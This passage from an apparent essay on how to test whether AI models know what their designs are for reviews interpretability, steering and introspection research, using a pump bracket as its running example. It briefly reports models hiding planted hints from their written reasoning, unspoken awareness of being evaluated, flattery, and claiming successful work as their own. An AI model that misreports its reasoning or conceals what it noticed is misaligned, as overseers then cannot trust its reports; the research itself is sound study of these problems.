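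Further tests can separate any two goals that would lead to different actions in some situation we can set up. An experimenter can swap the cheese for bread or feed the mouse first. An engineer who wonders whether a model designed a bracket for a pump or for any 20-kilogram load can ask for one to hold 20 kilograms of paint tins. If the model leaves out the rubber washers that absorb vibration, it was designing the first bracket for a pump. Some differences will always remain untested, so the engineer should describe the goal only as precisely as her tests allow. That is enough to decide whether to trust the next bracket, though it does not show that there is a single correct description of the model's goal.

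Rajcic and Søgaard also consider goals that an agent cannot affect. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wanders at random look the same. A stone can't move, so it does as well as any stone could. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is equally good for reaching the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard object that any agent then counts as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

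MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives all these cases a score of zero because, when every action leads to an equally good result, predictions based on the goal are no better than random guesses. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such a maze, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. That is true, but the score measures evidence, and we can only get evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese by putting it in a maze that has some.

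Rajcic and Søgaard's most serious objection is that the result depends on the formal model the investigator chooses. MacDermott and colleagues' model has a single agent whose surroundings do not react to it strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, she may be bad at following a scent, or she may be bluffing. To tell which, we need to model what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

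Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score means little without the assumptions behind it, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that the choice of variables can change the result a great deal. But some formal models predict new behaviour better than others, and this depends on the system as well as on the observer. Someone who supposes that GPT-OSS-20B wants only to reach the goal will predict its behaviour in mazes with useless keys less well than someone who allows for its being drawn to the key. An interpretationist can say that having a goal is just being predictable in this way. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions openly. In a design job, the engineer can make the setting more suitable by fixing the replies that the model gets from the simulator and the user, so that it isn't reacting to other agents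 who react to it.

Looking inside the system doesn't satisfy them either, because different systems may encode the same goal differently. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that saw only the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is a good reason not to expect every system to encode a goal in the same way. It is less of a problem for Arghal and colleagues, because they trained their probes on the activations of a single model.

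### Pursuing a goal and knowing what a product is for

Even a perfect measure of goal-directedness would not show whether a model knew what its bracket was for. Suppose the engineer sends a drawing of the bracket to a machine shop. The machinist gets every dimension right, but nobody has told him about the pump. He is pursuing the goal of matching the drawing without knowing what the bracket is for. If the engineer learns that the wall is plaster, the machinist will keep making the same bracket until she sends him a new drawing.

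A designer may also know exactly what a bracket is for and still do a poor job because she is bored and wants to go home. Someone who wants the pump to fall needs to know the bracket's purpose quite well, since he has to weaken the part that matters and leave the rest looking sound. A test that counted only successful brackets would miss what both of them know.

Rajcic and Søgaard mention a mouse that learns to find cheese by looking for something yellow. In a sense, it pursues the cheese without knowing that it is after cheese. Replacing the cheese with a yellow sponge would expose the mistake. A model that designs brackets only to pass a stress calculation may be in the same position.

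The engineer can test whether the model knows the purpose by varying the model's goal as well as the bracket's function. She can ask for the best bracket for the pump, then for the cheapest one that will last a month, and then for a list of changes that would make the first bracket fail soonest. A model that understands the purpose should use the same facts about the pump, the wall and the salt water each time, but in different ways. If it strengthens the area around the upper bolt in the first job, saves metal elsewhere in the second and names that bolt in the third, it probably knows what the bolt does for the pump, regardless of its goal.

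## Looking inside the model for a representation of purpose

A model might respond sensibly to every change in a job and still be following habits that happen to suit the engineer's tests. She can check this more directly by reading and altering the model's activations. This requires access to the model's weights, so with most commercial models only the developer can do it.

### How to test a candidate

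The first step is to find a feature that might represent the rib's function. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites the model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers read the texts that produce the highest values at each position in the list and guess what that position represents. A simpler method is to record the model's activations as it reads about parts that carry a load and parts that don't, then subtract one group's average from the other's.

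Suppose the engineer finds a feature that is strongly active whenever the model draws the rib. The feature might represent carrying a load, but it might also represent ribs, triangles or metal, so she has to vary form and function separately. A feature for carrying a load should respond to a rope sling, a stone corbel and a French sentence about a shelf support, none of which looks like the rib. It should respond much less to a decorative fin with the same shape as the rib.

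Beckmann and Queloz call these two properties sensitivity and specificity. The researchers who found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet checked that it reached its highest values only for that bridge, which ruled out a feature for bridges in general or for famous landmarks.

The engineer then steers the model by turning the feature up or down. Turning it up may only make the model write "load-bearing" more often, which tells her little about the design. The bracket itself has to change in the right way to give evidence about purpose. When she turns the feature up, the model should strengthen the arm where it bends most, and when she turns it down, the model should neglect the rib but still include the hole that drains salt water. She should also steer some randomly chosen features just as hard, because a big enough disturbance could spoil any design.

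### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can find information that plays no part in producing the output. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future numbers, although the task requires no planning.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a real example in rhyming couplets. They gave models a first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and had them write a second line that rhymed. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the first word of the new line. The models seemed to choose a rhyme at the line break and then write towards it.

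To test this, the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with ones recorded when the first line ended in a different word, such as "fear". If the rhyme depended on the activations at the line break, the second line should now rhyme with "fear". This happened 67 per cent of the time with Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. With the other 13 models it happened at most 7 per cent of the time, and with the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, only 2 per cent. Llama's rhyme depended instead on the activations at the word "fright" itself, and replacing those changed the rhyme 75 per cent of the time. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of words, but the gap between Gemma and the other models is too wide for that to matter much.

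They suggest that the line break may simply collect information from the word before it, and that later computation may not use that information. Similarly, when a model designs a bracket, a probe might decode "the rib stops the arm bending" from the end of the prompt even though the model copies the rib from an example drawing earlier in the prompt. The maze probes described earlier left a similar doubt.

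A failed intervention is also easy to misread. Anyone who had tested Llama only at the line break might have concluded that it wasn't using information about the rhyme, when it was using that information from one word earlier.

### Eyes in a drawing made of code

The work closest to a test of function concerns drawings. Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2025) on what happens inside Claude models when they read and write SVG, a format for pictures written as code. One line of SVG might draw a black circle of a certain size at a certain place.

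The researchers removed all comments and labels from the code for the drawings. In Claude 3.5 Haiku they found a feature that responded to circles drawn as eyes, to characters used as eyes in faces made of text, and to prose about eyes in several languages. A circle activated this feature only when it belonged to a larger drawing that had already activated features for a face. When the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for the face, the response disappeared, because the model reads code in order and had not yet reached the face.

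They then gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for a picture in a similar style. Without steering, it drew another smile. Steering against a feature called "say smile" produced a frown, and at about half that strength the mouth was a straight line. Steering towards "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. The researchers had found these features using ordinary sentences, yet steering them changed the shapes in a drawing. This is much better evidence than if steering had only made the model start talking about cats.

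The researchers also found mistakes. When they moved the code for a drawn dog's mouth away from the code for its eyes, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar and stayed active as far as the bell. In another dog drawing, made by a person, the nose activated no nose features until the researchers moved its line of code below the eyes. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. The steering results are examples, without success rates.

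The collar does not count against calling the feature a representation, since a representation must be capable of being wrong. But it suggests the model relied on rough cues, such as a rounded red shape that came soon after some eyes.

The eye feature responds to what the circle depicts, and nothing in the study suggests that it also represents seeing, which is what an eye is for. In a drawing, though, a part's purpose is usually to depict something, and whoever wrote this line of code wanted an eye there. So the feature seems to represent the circle's function within the picture, in roughly Cummins's sense. The picture as a whole may have another purpose, such as letting customers report that they were satisfied, and the experiments did not test whether the model represents that purpose.

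Depiction and function are easier to separate in an engineering drawing. Suppose a model writes SVG code for the pump bracket and includes two identical circles, one for a bolt hole and one for a hole that drains salt water. If one feature responds to the bolt hole and to other means of fastening, and another responds to the drain hole and to gutters and sluices, the model represents what the holes are for. Turning up the drainage feature should then move the drain hole to the lowest point, where the water collects. If it only adds more holes, the feature probably represents holes in general, not drainage.

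### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

The eye feature responds to code that is already there. A designer who understands a purpose should have it in mind earlier, while deciding what to draw. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) provides evidence that models do something like this. It found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit".

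At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote that the man's hunger was like a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model dropped the comparison and wrote a line ending in "habit". They also switched on a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, which produced lines such as "who tried to be helpful and green". The next line ended in the chosen word 70 per cent of the time.

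Switching on "green" makes a model write "green" sooner or later, which is not very surprising. It also changes the earlier words, and this is more interesting because it shows the model preparing for the ending. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a model plans only if the same internal representation causes it both to produce a certain word or idea later and to write something suitable beforehand.

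Their simplest test asks a model to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent "accountant" as the word to come. The researchers looked inside five Qwen-3 models. Only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably wrote "an" when it should. Features for "accountant" were active before the article appeared. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five made it more likely where a model had got it wrong. Boosting random features did not help.

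Researchers disagree about how common longer plans are. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and concluded that all of them plan. In one case, steering changed the end of a line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". Hanna and Ameisen found that even the larger Qwen-3 models often picked a rhyme early but seldom prepared for it in the rest of the line.

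Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Maar and colleagues count a plan to end on any word that rhymes with "light" as planning, while Hanna and Ameisen look for a plan to reach a particular word or idea. Maar and colleagues also steered at either the line break or the last word of the first line, whichever worked better. Steering at the last word may only change the word that the model looks back at when it produces the rhyme. Llama looked back at that word in this way in Ma and Rui's experiment.

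Maar and colleagues have better evidence from a test without steering. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had each model supply the missing word. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading up to that rhyme.

A plan to write "rabbit" concerns what to write, which is different from knowing what the writing is for. The step before that plan is closer to a purpose. The model needed a rhyme for "grab it", which brought up two candidate words, and one of them then shaped the line. An engineer would hope to find the same order when a model designs a part. A representation of keeping water off the bolt would become active first, then one of a drain hole, and the model would then slope the plate towards a hole it has not yet drawn.

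### Concepts, facts and principles

Representing a purpose could mean several things, and Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers of understanding help distinguish them. A model has conceptual understanding, the lowest tier, when a single feature connects the different forms in which something appears, as the eye feature does.

The next tier, understanding the state of the world, means connecting features into facts. Some of these facts are fixed in training, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. Others change as the model works. Othello-GPT has to update its record of the board after every move, since one move can flip many discs. It still predicted legal moves when researchers tested it on games with an opening they had kept out of its training, so it had not just memorised games.

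Principled understanding is the highest tier, in which a model stops relying on separate facts and uses a rule that connects them. The best example is a small network that learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, like hours on a clock, so that 55 plus 71 makes 13. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new sums right. Researchers examined its weights and found that it represented each number as a rotation around a circle and added the rotations.

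Knowing what a rib is for draws on all three tiers. The model needs a concept of carrying a load. It needs the fact that this rib keeps this arm from bending, and must revise that fact if it moves the bolt. To judge a bracket unlike any it has seen, it needs a principle, for example that a pump hung twice as far from the wall bends the arm twice as hard where the arm meets the wall.

A model could accurately represent the bracket's arm, the rib and the mechanics of bending without representing that the rib is there to prevent bending. The mechanics alone don't include that purpose, since a diving board obeys the same principle and is supposed to bend.

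### Reading goals as well as concepts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpreters of AI systems need to find propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case, and not just active concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Likewise, "the arm bends" could be a prediction, a goal or a supposition the model makes for a calculation.

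He proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which a second system would list a model's most important attitudes as they occur. A log for the bracket might record the goal of keeping the pump on the wall, then 90 per cent confidence that the arm will bend without a rib, and then the goal of adding one. Ideally the log would also link each entry to the ones that led to it. With an accurate log, the engineer could look up why the rib was there.

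In early 2025 Chalmers knew of no broad and reliable way to produce such a log. Each probe usually tests for one proposition, and researchers train it on cases where they already know the right answer. They can easily collect thousands of sentences known to be true or false, but cases where they know a model's goal are much harder to collect. Sparse autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for, but mostly they find concepts. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters people. This may mean that the model has the goal of flattering them, or only that it is flattering them. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever a model draws well-drained brackets might not represent the goal of drainage.

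The model also has to connect separate concepts correctly. If "rib", "hole", "stiffness" and "drainage" are all active, the engineer still needs to know which function the model assigns to which part. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues that begins to address this problem. They use probes to identify the names and countries in a short text, then to determine from the activations which name goes with which country, for example that Greg lives in Italy. A similar probe could show which function the model assigns to each part.

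Chalmers does not require these attitudes to belong to a mind. In a broad sense of "goal", he is willing to say that a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees. This makes the project easier to start, but finding a goal in this sense would not show much understanding, since the bracket optimiser arguably has one too.

### Criteria for a belief about function

Beliefs are easier to look for inside a model than goals. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four criteria that an internal state should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. The criteria apply naturally to a probe meant to detect whether a model believes that a certain part carries the load.

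Accuracy means that the probe's readings are mostly right on questions whose answers the model ought to know. The engineer would test the probe on table legs, roof beams and other parts whose functions nobody disputes. A probe can pass such a test for the wrong reason, because in any set of examples many other properties coincide with the correct answer. For example, load-bearing parts are often thick, so the probe may be detecting thickness.

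Coherence means that the probe's readings are consistent with one another. If it reads "the rib stops the arm bending" as true, it should also read "the arm would bend without the rib" as true and "the rib does not stop the arm bending" as false. This is hard to achieve. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested other researchers' probes, which were trained to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the set included sentences with "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

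Uniformity means that the same way of reading the activations works across subjects, so a probe trained on furniture should also work on pump brackets. This criterion is partly for convenience, since a model might track functions one way for furniture and another for machines and still be tracking them. But then the engineer could not trust her probe on an unfamiliar kind of product, which is where she most needs it. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from other researchers, who found that truth seemed to lie along different directions in the activations even for positive and negative statements about cities.

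The remaining criterion, use, requires the state to affect the output as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that belief. For the bracket, the engineer would push "the rib stops the arm bending" towards false and see whether the model thickens the arm to compensate.

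It is hard to test whether a model uses a belief because, as in the behavioural tests, the belief's effect depends on the goal. If researchers change a noun from plural to singular inside a model, the next word should change from "are" to "is". Changing a belief about the rib has no such fixed result. For example, a model whose goal is to save metal might remove the rib without replacing it. The engineer therefore has to state the goal clearly in the prompt before she steers the model.

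### Who chooses the labels

People, or sometimes other models, name the features. Just under half of the units in the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet seemed interpretable, and Chalmers notes that Claude did the interpreting. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published successes. They grouped and labelled features by hand, but did so before measuring the effects of steering, so the results could have proved the labels wrong.

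An engineer can test the feature's label further by judging designs without knowing which ones were steered. She could have a colleague steer the feature while the model generates half of a set of bracket designs, then give her the whole set in random order. If she can pick out the steered designs and say that they carry the load differently, the result supports the label. If she notices only that they are thicker, the label needs changing.

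A deeper version of the objection concerns attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit a system equally well, even when the interpreter considers the system's internal organisation and assumes it is rational. If so, a thought log would partly record the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either find stricter constraints on interpretation or give up the idea that the best interpretation determines what a system believes.

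Behaviour alone may fit both a model whose goal is to keep the pump up and one whose goal is to pass the stress calculation. Steering reduces this problem. If researchers can change how the model treats the calculation without changing how it treats the pump, they have a reason to prefer one interpretation.

### Several mechanisms at once

Models often reach one answer by more than one route. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas, which helped to activate features for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step, but they also found a shortcut that bypassed this step.

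When a model can reach the same output by more than one route, an experiment that leaves the output unchanged is harder to interpret. Suppose the engineer switches off a feature that represents carrying loads and the model still draws the rib. The feature may have had no influence, or the model may have drawn the same rib from its memory of standard brackets. She can separate these explanations with a job for which they predict different results, such as the floor-standing pump that needs no rib. If switching off the feature now makes the model add a useless rib, the feature had been preventing the model from adding one out of habit.

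Beckmann and Queloz call this arrangement a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which deep and shallow ones work side by side with little central control. The better mechanism does not always determine the output. Some models contain a circuit that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but they are still more likely to reject a valid argument with absurd premises, because other mechanisms respond to the content. Othello-GPT appears to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules may be enough. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing and overriding them.

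They also describe a way to weaken the shallow mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model's weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and recalling facts, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically. An engineer could try this on a model that designs brackets. If the altered model still puts the rib in the right place for an unusual load, it is less likely to have copied the rib from a manual.

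Finding a feature that represents load-bearing somewhere in a model therefore does not explain why the model drew a particular rib. Even in the "accountant" test, the planning features accounted for only a modest share of the influence on the next word, probably because much of the rest came from features that promoted either "a" or "an". The engineer has to trace the run that produced the rib and estimate how much the load-bearing feature contributed to the decision. She should repeat this for several other designs, because the model may rely on that feature for an unusual bracket and on familiar patterns for an ordinary one.

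## Asking the model what it intended

Asking the model why it drew the rib takes a few seconds, whereas tracing the rib through the model's activations takes a lot of work and access to the weights. The model will usually give a clear and sensible answer, but it could give the same answer about a rib that somebody else had drawn. Any engineer can see from the finished bracket that the rib stops the arm bending, and a language model can work this out from the drawing in the same way.

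A model's explanation may also leave out what influenced its output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned them in only a minority of cases. A model that copied its rib from an example drawing might likewise explain the rib entirely in terms of bending.

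### What a good report depends on

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) sets conditions for a model's report about itself to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. This dependence must run inside the model, which rules out a model that works out its aims by rereading its own answer. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not just output whatever concept is active. Lindsey did not demonstrate this last condition directly.

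The explanation of the rib might be accurate but meet none of the other conditions. To test this, an experimenter has to change the model's earlier state without changing the text.

### Putting a word in the model's mouth

In the experiment that bears most directly on intention, Lindsey showed a Claude model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then wrote the model's reply himself, which is called prefilling. In one case the reply was "bread", which had nothing to do with the sentence. He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or it was an accident. Models usually answered that it was an accident.

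That answer alone proves little, because anyone reading the conversation could see that "bread" was an odd reply. So Lindsey repeated the test with a hidden change. He added a pattern of activations that represents bread to the model's activations at the sentence, before the prefilled reply. (He calls this form of steering concept injection.) The model now accepted "bread" as its own word and made up a reason it had come to mind.

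Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, and counted how often the model called its reply an accident. For Claude Opus 4.1, injecting the matching concept lowered this rate when he did it slightly more than halfway through the model's layers. As a control, he injected a random other concept to see whether any disturbance would have the same effect. He also tested whether the model could still repeat the sentence, in case the injection had garbled its reading.

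The visible words were the same in every version, so the different answers must have come from the activations. The effect did not appear when Lindsey injected "bread" after the reply, at the question about whether the model had meant it. If injecting a word just made the model more willing to accept that word as intended, the later injection should have worked too. The model seems to check the reply against what it had been about to say.

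This is encouraging, but the model's answer was false, since it had not chosen the word, and it also invented the reason it gave. A model's claim that it meant to draw a drain hole may therefore depend on a real earlier state, while its stated reason for drawing one does not.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a similar check in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, started its answer with "Haggis is", and then asked it whether somebody else had written the beginning. Across five topics, the probability that it would report a prefilled beginning was between 56 and 99 per cent. They then replaced the activations it had stored while reading the question with ones from a conversation that asked it to describe haggis. This lowered the probability to 16 per cent for one topic and under 1 per cent for the rest.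 The opposite swap could make the model deny writing answers it had written.

The swap worked even after the answer was finished, so the model makes this comparison when asked, not while writing. But the stored activations carried both the question and any plan. If the swap changed the model's representation of the question to "describe haggis", an answer about haggis would match the question even without a stored plan. The experiment with "bread" is better evidence of a stored intention because the injected concept was not part of the question.

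### Noticing an inserted thought

In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. He represented each of 50 randomly chosen words by recording the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracting the average activations for other words.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injected thought and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey found no false alarms from any generally released Claude model in 100 trials without an injection. In successful answers, the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

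Lindsey warns that models usually fail. He used only a few prompts, and injected thoughts do not occur in ordinary use. When he simply asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. He also thinks much of the detail in successful answers, such as a remark that a thought felt "overly intense", may be embellishment.

These rates make a positive report much more informative than silence. Suppose a model notices one injection in five and never raises a false alarm. If half the trials contain an injection, the chance that a trial contained one falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent when the model reports nothing. An engineer should be similarly slow to conclude from a model's silence that it had no purpose in mind.

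### Knowing that something changed, but not what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Qwen detected 54 per cent of injections at its best layer, but named at most 14 per cent correctly at any layer. Llama's highest rates were 32 per cent for detection and 13 per cent for naming. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one.

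When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas partial access to the injected concept should have produced guesses that resembled it. Qwen's wrong guesses also came early, about 12 words into its answer, while correct ones took up to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without detecting its content. The injection then keeps pushing the model towards the concept until it says the word.

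Visible text also helped the models name the concept. When the researchers put the injected word into an earlier reply, Qwen's rate of correct naming at one layer rose from 6 to 24 per cent, while detection improved much less. A model may explain its bracket in a similar way, using a faint internal signal that it meant something and taking the reason from the drawing.

The researchers also asked steered models questions whose answer was plainly no. At one setting, Qwen answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than this, so a bias towards saying yes does not explain the whole effect, though it may in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to say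 yes to any question.

Detecting an injected thought and naming it also rely on largely separate mechanisms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined Google's Gemma3-27B and found features that normally push the model to answer "no" when asked about an injected thought. An injection activates many other features, each sensitive to certain kinds of disturbance, and together these suppress the "no" features. The model names the concept using later layers.

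The model acquires this ability in training that comes after its basic training on text. Before that, Gemma reported injections about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there had been one. Later training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 11 to 64 per cent and false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts, which is another reason to give little weight to a denial.

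### Whether this is introspection

A car's oil light monitors the car, but nobody would say the car introspects. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a similar objection to these experiments. On some philosophical views, introspecting means forming a representation about another of one's own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became too large. Its reports might be reliable, but the rule would not represent what the activations meant.

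Singh and colleagues tested what models detect by adding trials in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, but they often reported these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models seem to detect that something is unusual without recognizing it as a change to their activations.

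Defenders have several replies. Singh and colleagues themselves accept that a system could represent its own state without knowing where the state came from. Someone with a tune in their head knows that it is there, even if they can't say whether they heard it on the radio. Lederman and Mahowald add that detecting an anomaly without being able to identify it fits an influential account of human introspection, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 argument that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour after the fact. Lindsey claims only that models have a limited, functional kind of awareness, and he suggests an anomaly detector as one possible mechanism.

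*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives the defenders some direct support. Its experiments changed a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed, and the model's reports changed with the hidden states. The study concludes that, before it answers, the model processes information about its state and regulates whether to express it. This is more than an impulse to say a word, but it doesn't settle whether the model represents its states in the sense that Singh and colleagues require.

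The engineer can leave that question open, because she mainly needs to know whether the report depends on what guided the design. A view held by the philosopher Alex Byrne, whom Singh and colleagues cite, matters more to her. He holds that people can find out what they believe by considering the world. For example, someone who wonders whether they believe it is raining can look out of the window. Similarly, a model can fairly report its belief about the rib by thinking about ribs. It can't recover its past intention that way, because it may have drawn a hole to save weight but now think the hole is good for drainage.

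### Results from later in 2026

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, could often tell whether earlier replies were their own. But the models relied partly on style and formatting, and some were more likely to claim work as their own if it was successful.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) suggests why some of a model's reports may be more accurate than others. It describes a small collection of patterns in Claude's activations, each linked to a word, that Claude can report on and use for silent reasoning. Claude is less able to report on the rest of its processing. If the pattern for "drainage" was in this collection when Claude drew the hole, its later explanation may be based on that pattern. But Claude may have nothing to report if the hole came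 from other learned processing, and it could still give a plausible reason.

A model can also fail to report an important state. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state they call pain. It changed the model's behaviour, and they could still read it from the activations where the answer formed. The model could also learn to name it without error. Yet when asked about it, including while it was present, the model reported it almost no more often than in matched controls. The one exception was an excess of 2.2 percentage points.

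On 4 December, *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviewed a year of this research and reran the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks that other explanations generally undermine the case for introspection without refuting it. The models most likely to be able to introspect belong to companies that don't let outsiders alter the models' activations, so Shiller reasonably concludes that researchers inside those companies now have to show that their models are different.

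### Taking a report that counts

Patent courts hear an inventor's own testimony but require corroboration. A model's account of what it intended needs at least as much corroboration, because the model may have no access to that information. But an engineer can return to the same point in a conversation and question the model again as often as she likes, whereas nobody could question Goff again as he was in 1986.

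She should ask in the conversation that produced the bracket, before anyone has tested it. If she has to reload the conversation, she should use the same model and include everything the model wrote, including any hidden reasoning, so that it can recompute nearly the same activations. She should ask each question in a separate branch of the conversation, as in the tests of belief.

A question about what the model intended should not suggest a purpose, because wording like "Is this hole for drainage?" encourages the model to say yes. It is better to ask which features the model included for a reason and which it could drop, and to let it answer that it had no particular reason.

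The engineer should then show the same conversation to a different model and ask what the designer intended. If the second model explains the hole equally well, the designer's report adds nothing. Singh and colleagues applied a similar control to earlier studies in which models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better, so the models had not needed to introspect.

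She can also adapt the "bread" experiment. She could secretly alter one feature in half of 20 designs, such as moving a drain hole from the left of the bolt to the right. Both positions must work equally well, and she must redraw every design in the same style, or a careful reader could spot the change. She then asks the model whether it meant to put the hole there. A model that guessed would get at least 16 of the 20 right only about once in 170 attempts. If the model does that well and an outside model doesn't, it is probably using something from its earlier state.

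Even then, the engineer knows only that the model meant to put the hole there, not what the hole was for. To find out, she needs the model to predict how it would change the design under other conditions. If it says the hole is for drainage, she should ask what it would do with the hole if the pump stood in a dry room, and what it would change if the bracket hung upside down. She then gives it those jobs in separate branches of the conversation, without mentioning its predictions. If it said it would leave out the hole in a dry room but draws it anyway, its stated reason probably did not guide the design. Accurate predictions are stronger evidence if the outside model, which has seen the same conversation, predicts the designing model's changes less accurately.

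If the engineer has access to the weights, she can compare the model's report with its activations from when it drew the hole. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from those words. When they used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The method could also reveal a purpose that a designer left out of its report. But the training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activations, not directly for being faithful, so she should use steering to check what she reads.

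She could inject "saving weight" into the model's activations just before the hole, leave the drawing unchanged, and ask the model what the hole is for. As in Lindsey's experiment, she should also inject an unrelated concept at the same point and, in a separate test, inject "saving weight" only after the drawing. If the stated reason changes from drainage to weight only when "saving weight" is injected before the hole, the model's answer depends on more than the drawing.

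## Weighing the evidence in a particular case

A model's log, predictions, activations and own account of what it intended may conflict, and someone still has to decide the case. Patent courts have long made such decisions using inventors' notebooks, letters and memories. Most of the evidence they ask for has a rough counterpart in the tests on models.

| What patent law asks for | Nearest test on a model | How well they match |
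|---|---|---|
| A definite idea of the complete invention | A plan, logged before the output, that an engineer can follow without much further research | Well, once the investigator has removed whatever the prompt supplied |
| An idea that stays the same until the invention works | A comparison of the plan with the finished design | Well, but only within one run or conversation |
| Timely recognition of the features that define the invention | Rankings and predictions, with reasons, from before the test results | Well |
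| Corroboration independent of the inventor's word | Agreement between the model's behaviour and its activations | Loosely |
| Proof that the invention works for its purpose | A laboratory or field test of the output | Well, but this is evidence about the output, not its maker |
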